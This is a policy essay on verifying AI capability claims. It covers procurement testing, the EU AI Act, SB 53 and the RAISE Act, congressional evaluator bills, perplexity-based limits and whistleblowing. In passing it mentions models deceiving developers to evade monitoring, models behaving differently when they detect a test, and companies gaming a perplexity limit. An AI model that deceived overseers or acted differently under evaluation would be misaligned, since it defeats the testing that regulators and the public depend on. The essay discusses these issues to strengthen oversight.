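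The Mythos tests show the limits of this argument. Repeating Anthropic's warning in April 2026 without checking it would have been criti-hype, yet the British institute's tests soon supported the warning. Vinsel's advice is sound as a demand for independent evidence, but it does not show that any particular danger is imaginary.

In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk he posted on his newsletter How to Think About Technology, Vinsel says that AI tools have clearly become useful for historical research. He expects most people to adopt them slowly and to trust their own experience over the hype. Experience is a good corrective to hype for a historian, who can stop using a tool that doesn't work. But a regulator assessing a claim about a serious attack on the power grid can't wait for experience in the same way.

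Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should pay less attention to how fast AI progresses and more to how people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species with its own plans. They argue that a long chain of events connects a new capability to its effects on society, and that companies, professions and governments can intervene along the way. They favour resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harms that nobody predicted.

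Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast society transforms. People often mistake this view for a prediction that AI will stop improving. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, thinks the framework will hold unless there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that makes AI better.

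Some results from 2026 fit this view. AI coding tools increased the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software, because people remained the bottleneck. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between tasks with easily verified answers and more open-ended work. The year's mathematical breakthroughs fit this pattern, since a computer can check a proof. When the researchers had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. But the agents wrote them before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with better models.

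The theory fits hacking less well. A hospital may take years to adopt a new AI system, but a criminal can use one without waiting for approval. If AI's hacking ability doubles every few months, defenders may have little time to act between a new capability and the first attack. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that this is a reason to strengthen the defenders. Trump's order does some of that by setting up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and it aims to get security tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

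Others think that governments underrate frontier AI itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and that governance and technical safety work are extremely urgent. People who hold this view expect capabilities to arrive before governments are ready. Progress in hacking during 2026 supports that prediction. It was faster than even the British institute's revised forecast, and the White House reversed its policy within weeks of seeing Mythos.

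That evidence is much weaker support for the camp's larger fear, that people will lose control of AI altogether. Obsolete reports that many of these experts never based their case on human-level AI arriving soon. One disappointing model therefore doesn't refute their position, but for the same reason, no single year's results can test it very well.

Governments can sometimes act on both views. An official could look for independent evidence before accepting a claim, as Vinsel's criticism suggests, and strengthen hospitals' computer systems whether or not the claim is true. The views conflict most when a government has to decide whether to restrict a model before anyone has used it. Kapoor and colleagues object to relying mainly on slowing AI progress to keep people safe. Someone who expects a sudden leap in capability may think it would be too late to act once a model is in use.

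### Capabilities that companies keep quiet

Vendors' silence can also mislead a regulator. If vendors announce 95% of 200 real capabilities and 10% of 800 absent ones, they stay silent about 10 real capabilities and 720 absent ones. An unannounced capability then has only about a 1% chance of existing. If vendors kept half of their real capabilities secret, that chance would rise to 12%, and a regulator who took silence as reassurance would be wrong far more often.

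Companies may stay quiet to hide their progress from competitors, avoid new rules or keep a dangerous tool away from criminals. Even after Anthropic announced Mythos, most researchers could not test it. If a company has not announced an internal model, outsiders may not even know to ask about it.

Some sceptical research is less reassuring than it looks, because a study can accurately show that the best public model fails at a task while a stronger model inside a company succeeds. Weak test settings can also make a model look less capable than it is, as they did with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. An official who reads only studies of public models will tend to underestimate what the most advanced models can do.

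Trump's order lets the government learn about models still in development, but only if the developer asks for an assessment. The 30 days of early access come before a planned release to trusted partners, so they may never begin if a company keeps its strongest model for its own research.

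## What would make capability claims checkable?

Buyers can check a claim most directly, because they can refuse to pay until they have tested the product. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued two memoranda that partly require this.

### Trials on the buyer's own data

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), by the budget office's director, requires agencies to test AI products "to the greatest extent practicable" before they award a contract. The rule covers contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025 and older contracts they renew after that.

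Contracts must also let the agency keep testing after the sale. For its own evaluations, the agency has to choose the test data. The data should resemble what the system will process in use, and the vendor should not be able to see them, so that it can't train on them. The agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it then has to watch closely and, if practicable, obtain results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce.

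Vought also encourages, but does not require, agencies to tie payment to measured results and to make vendors meet a performance standard before installing a new version. The performance standard would help with models that change after the sale, since the agency could insist on going back to the old version if the new one did worse.

Tests on a buyer's own data can expose an optimistic figure, as the University of Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model did. But no published study seems to show whether the memo has changed what agencies buy.

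A trial can also be too small to test a claim reliably. Suppose an agency will buy software that reads benefit forms if it gets at least 95% of the test forms right. Software with a true accuracy of 90% would pass a 20-form test 39% of the time. With three attempts on fresh forms, it would pass at least once 77% of the time. With 100 forms and a single attempt, its chance of passing would fall to about 6%. The agency therefore has to set the number of forms and attempts before it sees any results.

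Payment by results has its own weakness, because the vendor will work toward whatever the contract measures. New York's formula for ShotSpotter ignored false alarms, so a bonus based on it would have rewarded the company for sending more alerts. Vought tells agencies to consider whether their metrics match the outcome they want, but an agency without technical staff may not notice a mismatch.

The memo exempts intelligence agencies, AI inside national security systems, and common commercial products that happen to contain AI, such as word processors. It also doesn't bind cities, school districts or private hospitals, which have fewer people who can run a test.

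The companion memo deals with AI already in use. National Law Review explains that agencies must stop or pause any "high-impact" AI that fails to meet minimum practices, and must publish their reasons if they waive those practices. AI is high-impact if its output is the main basis for a decision with serious effects on someone's rights, safety or access to services. With a waiver, an agency can therefore keep using a system that falls short, but it has to disclose that it is doing so.

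### Who gets to see the results

Under Vought's memo, a contract must not stop an agency from "internally disclosing" how the vendor tests its product or what the tests found. A vendor could still insist that the results stay inside the government. The memo also requires a shared online collection of advice on buying AI, but only for federal executive agencies. If a federal hospital found that a note-writing tool invented diagnoses, a county hospital considering the same tool might not hear about it.

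A right to publish would help others a great deal and burden the buyer little. The buyer could publish its methods and scores but not the test cases, which would address the usual objection that a vendor could train its next model on a published test. Security is a harder problem, because a detailed report on what a weapon scanner misses would also help someone get a weapon past it.

### Declared accuracy in the European Union

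The EU's AI Act requires the seller of a "high-risk" system to state how accurate it is. Such systems include many that employers use to choose staff, banks use to judge borrowers and schools use to assess students. Article 15 requires the system's instructions to declare its "levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics". Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the accuracy that the seller has tested and that users can expect, along with known circumstances that could affect it.

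These duties would supply much of the information that American vendors leave out when a city asks for it. But the EU has postponed them until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. There is therefore no evidence yet of how well they work.

A vendor could comply and still leave buyers with the wrong impression. The Act doesn't set one metric or a minimum score for every system. The makers of most stand-alone systems assess their own compliance, and national authorities check later. The maker of the imaginary stadium detector could truthfully declare 95% accuracy and leave out its sensitivity and false alarm rate.

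### False statements about catastrophic risk

Advertising and securities law usually don't cover what a developer tells legislators, because the developer isn't selling them anything. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of that gap. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, it prohibits developers from making "any materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, how they manage that risk, or whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

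A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer whose tests show that its model can help someone make a biological weapon would therefore break the law by telling a senator that it can't. The ban should also apply to a developer that invents a danger to impress investors. It does not cover a false promise that the next model will cure cancer.

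Legislators weakened SB 53 before they passed it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they exempted statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances" and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A developer might therefore be able to defend an untested statement if it was sincere and reasonable, whereas an advertiser needs evidence before it makes a claim. The maximum penalty is also small, since a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which the stricter reporting duties begin, earns that much in less than a day.

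The ban could make developers say less. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the safest course for a company is now to avoid discussing catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts. This seems likely to some extent, but large developers can't stay silent altogether. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that they must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. About every three months they must also send a state agency any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, so officials could learn about a dangerous model that a company has never announced.

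Developers must also report serious incidents. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

SB 53 may cover fewer models than its drafters expected. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, far below outsiders' estimates. If McCandlish's figure includes every stage of training, the law may not treat those models as frontier models, however capable they are.

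New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also prohibits large developers from making false statements. It requires them to publish their safety practices and promptly report serious safety problems. They must register with the state by January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

On November 17, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also handle privacy, digital scams, chatbots' responses to suicidal users and fake intimate images. Few states have even this much capacity. In a November survey of state technology officials that StateScoop cites, 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56% had no dedicated AI budget.

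A state has to find out what is true to enforce a ban on false statements. A lawyer can compare a developer's public statement with its internal test results, but if the tests were poor, somebody has to run better ones.

### Evaluators inside the company

The British AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview are the best evidence that outside evaluators can check a vendor's capability claims. The tests supported Anthropic's warning about the model's hacking ability, but the institute needed early access to the model to run them.

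Three proposals in the US Congress would give evaluators a firmer footing. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status on December 4, 2026 | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House | Bill from Senator Adam Schiff | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan |
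| Who tests the models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a developer must do | Meet safety standards that the government sets | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to make claims checkable. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, so the company could not avoid testing by keeping its strongest model for its own research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give them a financial reason not to exaggerate their safeguards. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If AI's hacking ability kept doubling every 4.7 months, as the British institute estimated in February 2026, it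 would grow about fourteenfold in that time.

None of the three is law. The FRONTIER Act has changed the most since July. Its sponsors then wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place. The White House has moved faster, and its Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

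One objection to mandatory testing is its cost. Evaluators who understand frontier models could earn far more by building them, and the government's testing center gets only $10 million a year. StateScoop reports that another draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for the center. Developers would also have to spend money and time on testing, which a small company can spare less easily than OpenAI can.

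Developers also worry about leaks. An evaluator inside a company would see unreleased models and training methods that competitors and foreign governments would like to have. Strict confidentiality could reduce that risk, but the public would then get the evaluator's conclusion without the evidence behind it.

Capture is probably the hardest objection to answer. An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, because the developer can hire someone else next year. Government evaluators don't depend on the developer for their wages, but some may hope to work there later. Developers can also try to shape the law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress for being weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and thought the company's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

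A developer could pass an honest evaluation and still make inaccurate public claims. It might submit a version with stricter safeguards than the one it sells, or give the testers too little time to find much. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. An evaluator with access to the developer's records and the product customers use would be harder to mislead than one given a login for a week.

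### Perplexity as a common measure

Evaluators could compare companies more easily if every developer reported the same metric. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

Before each token, meaning a word or part of a word, a language model gives a probability to everything that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next:

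perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of those probabilities)

Suppose a model gave the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better predictors have lower perplexity. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of a model's training.

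OpenAI published this figure for 13 models, using text from its own code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the research group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

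Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. Perplexity has an advantage here over most benchmarks because they stop being informative once models score close to 100%.

But perplexity misses whatever a model learns later. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shared Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Faisal gives these figures from Kaplan's article, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines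 many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. An official who relied on perplexity alone could also have concluded that AI had stalled. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

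In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning once they could not improve pretraining.

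Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the word "unbelievable" a probability of 1/16. If one treats it as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. The second model looks much better, although both predicted the word equally well. Developers could fix this problem by measuring loss per character. They would also have to use the same test text, and OpenAI can't easily share text from its private code.

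Companies could also game a limit on pre-training perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A company could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite, and the company could claim to be far from the limit. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but subtler ones would be harder to catch. A company with a reason to exaggerate its models' capabilities to investors also has a reason to understate them if a strong result would stop its work.

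Larsen and colleagues still support a limit because they think it would slow development somewhat and companies could improve the standard over time. They want a third party to enforce it, which Pachocki's proposal does not provide for. According to Faisal, Kaplan would prefer several measures, including a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent auditors inside the companies. People on both sides of the dispute therefore think outsiders need to check the results, whichever measures the companies choose.

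### What employees can report

Employees often know a claim is false long before outsiders do. Staff at the shopping app Nate allegedly knew the automation was missing at least a year before a journalist publicly questioned it.

SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. Legislators removed contractors from the protection, although developers may use contractors to test their models.

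The protection does not help an engineer who knows that a sepsis model misses most cases, because that is not a catastrophic risk under the law's definition. Older laws cover some ordinary overclaims. The SEC protects people who report securities fraud to it and can pay them a share of large penalties. Under the False Claims Act, someone who knows a vendor has cheated the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Neither law is much use to an employee whose company has misled only its private customers.

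In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes one of them as believing that it was "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company accused the three of breaching its trust and breaking its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator. The public can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages.

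SB 53's list of recipients for employee reports does not include outside evaluators. An employee who tells an evaluator that a test was misleading may therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general, even though the evaluator is more likely to understand the problem. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list and require them to keep trade secrets confidential.

An employee also has to know a claim is false before reporting it. If Nate's founder hid the automation figures from most of his staff, as prosecutors say, those employees would have had little more than a suspicion to take to the authorities.
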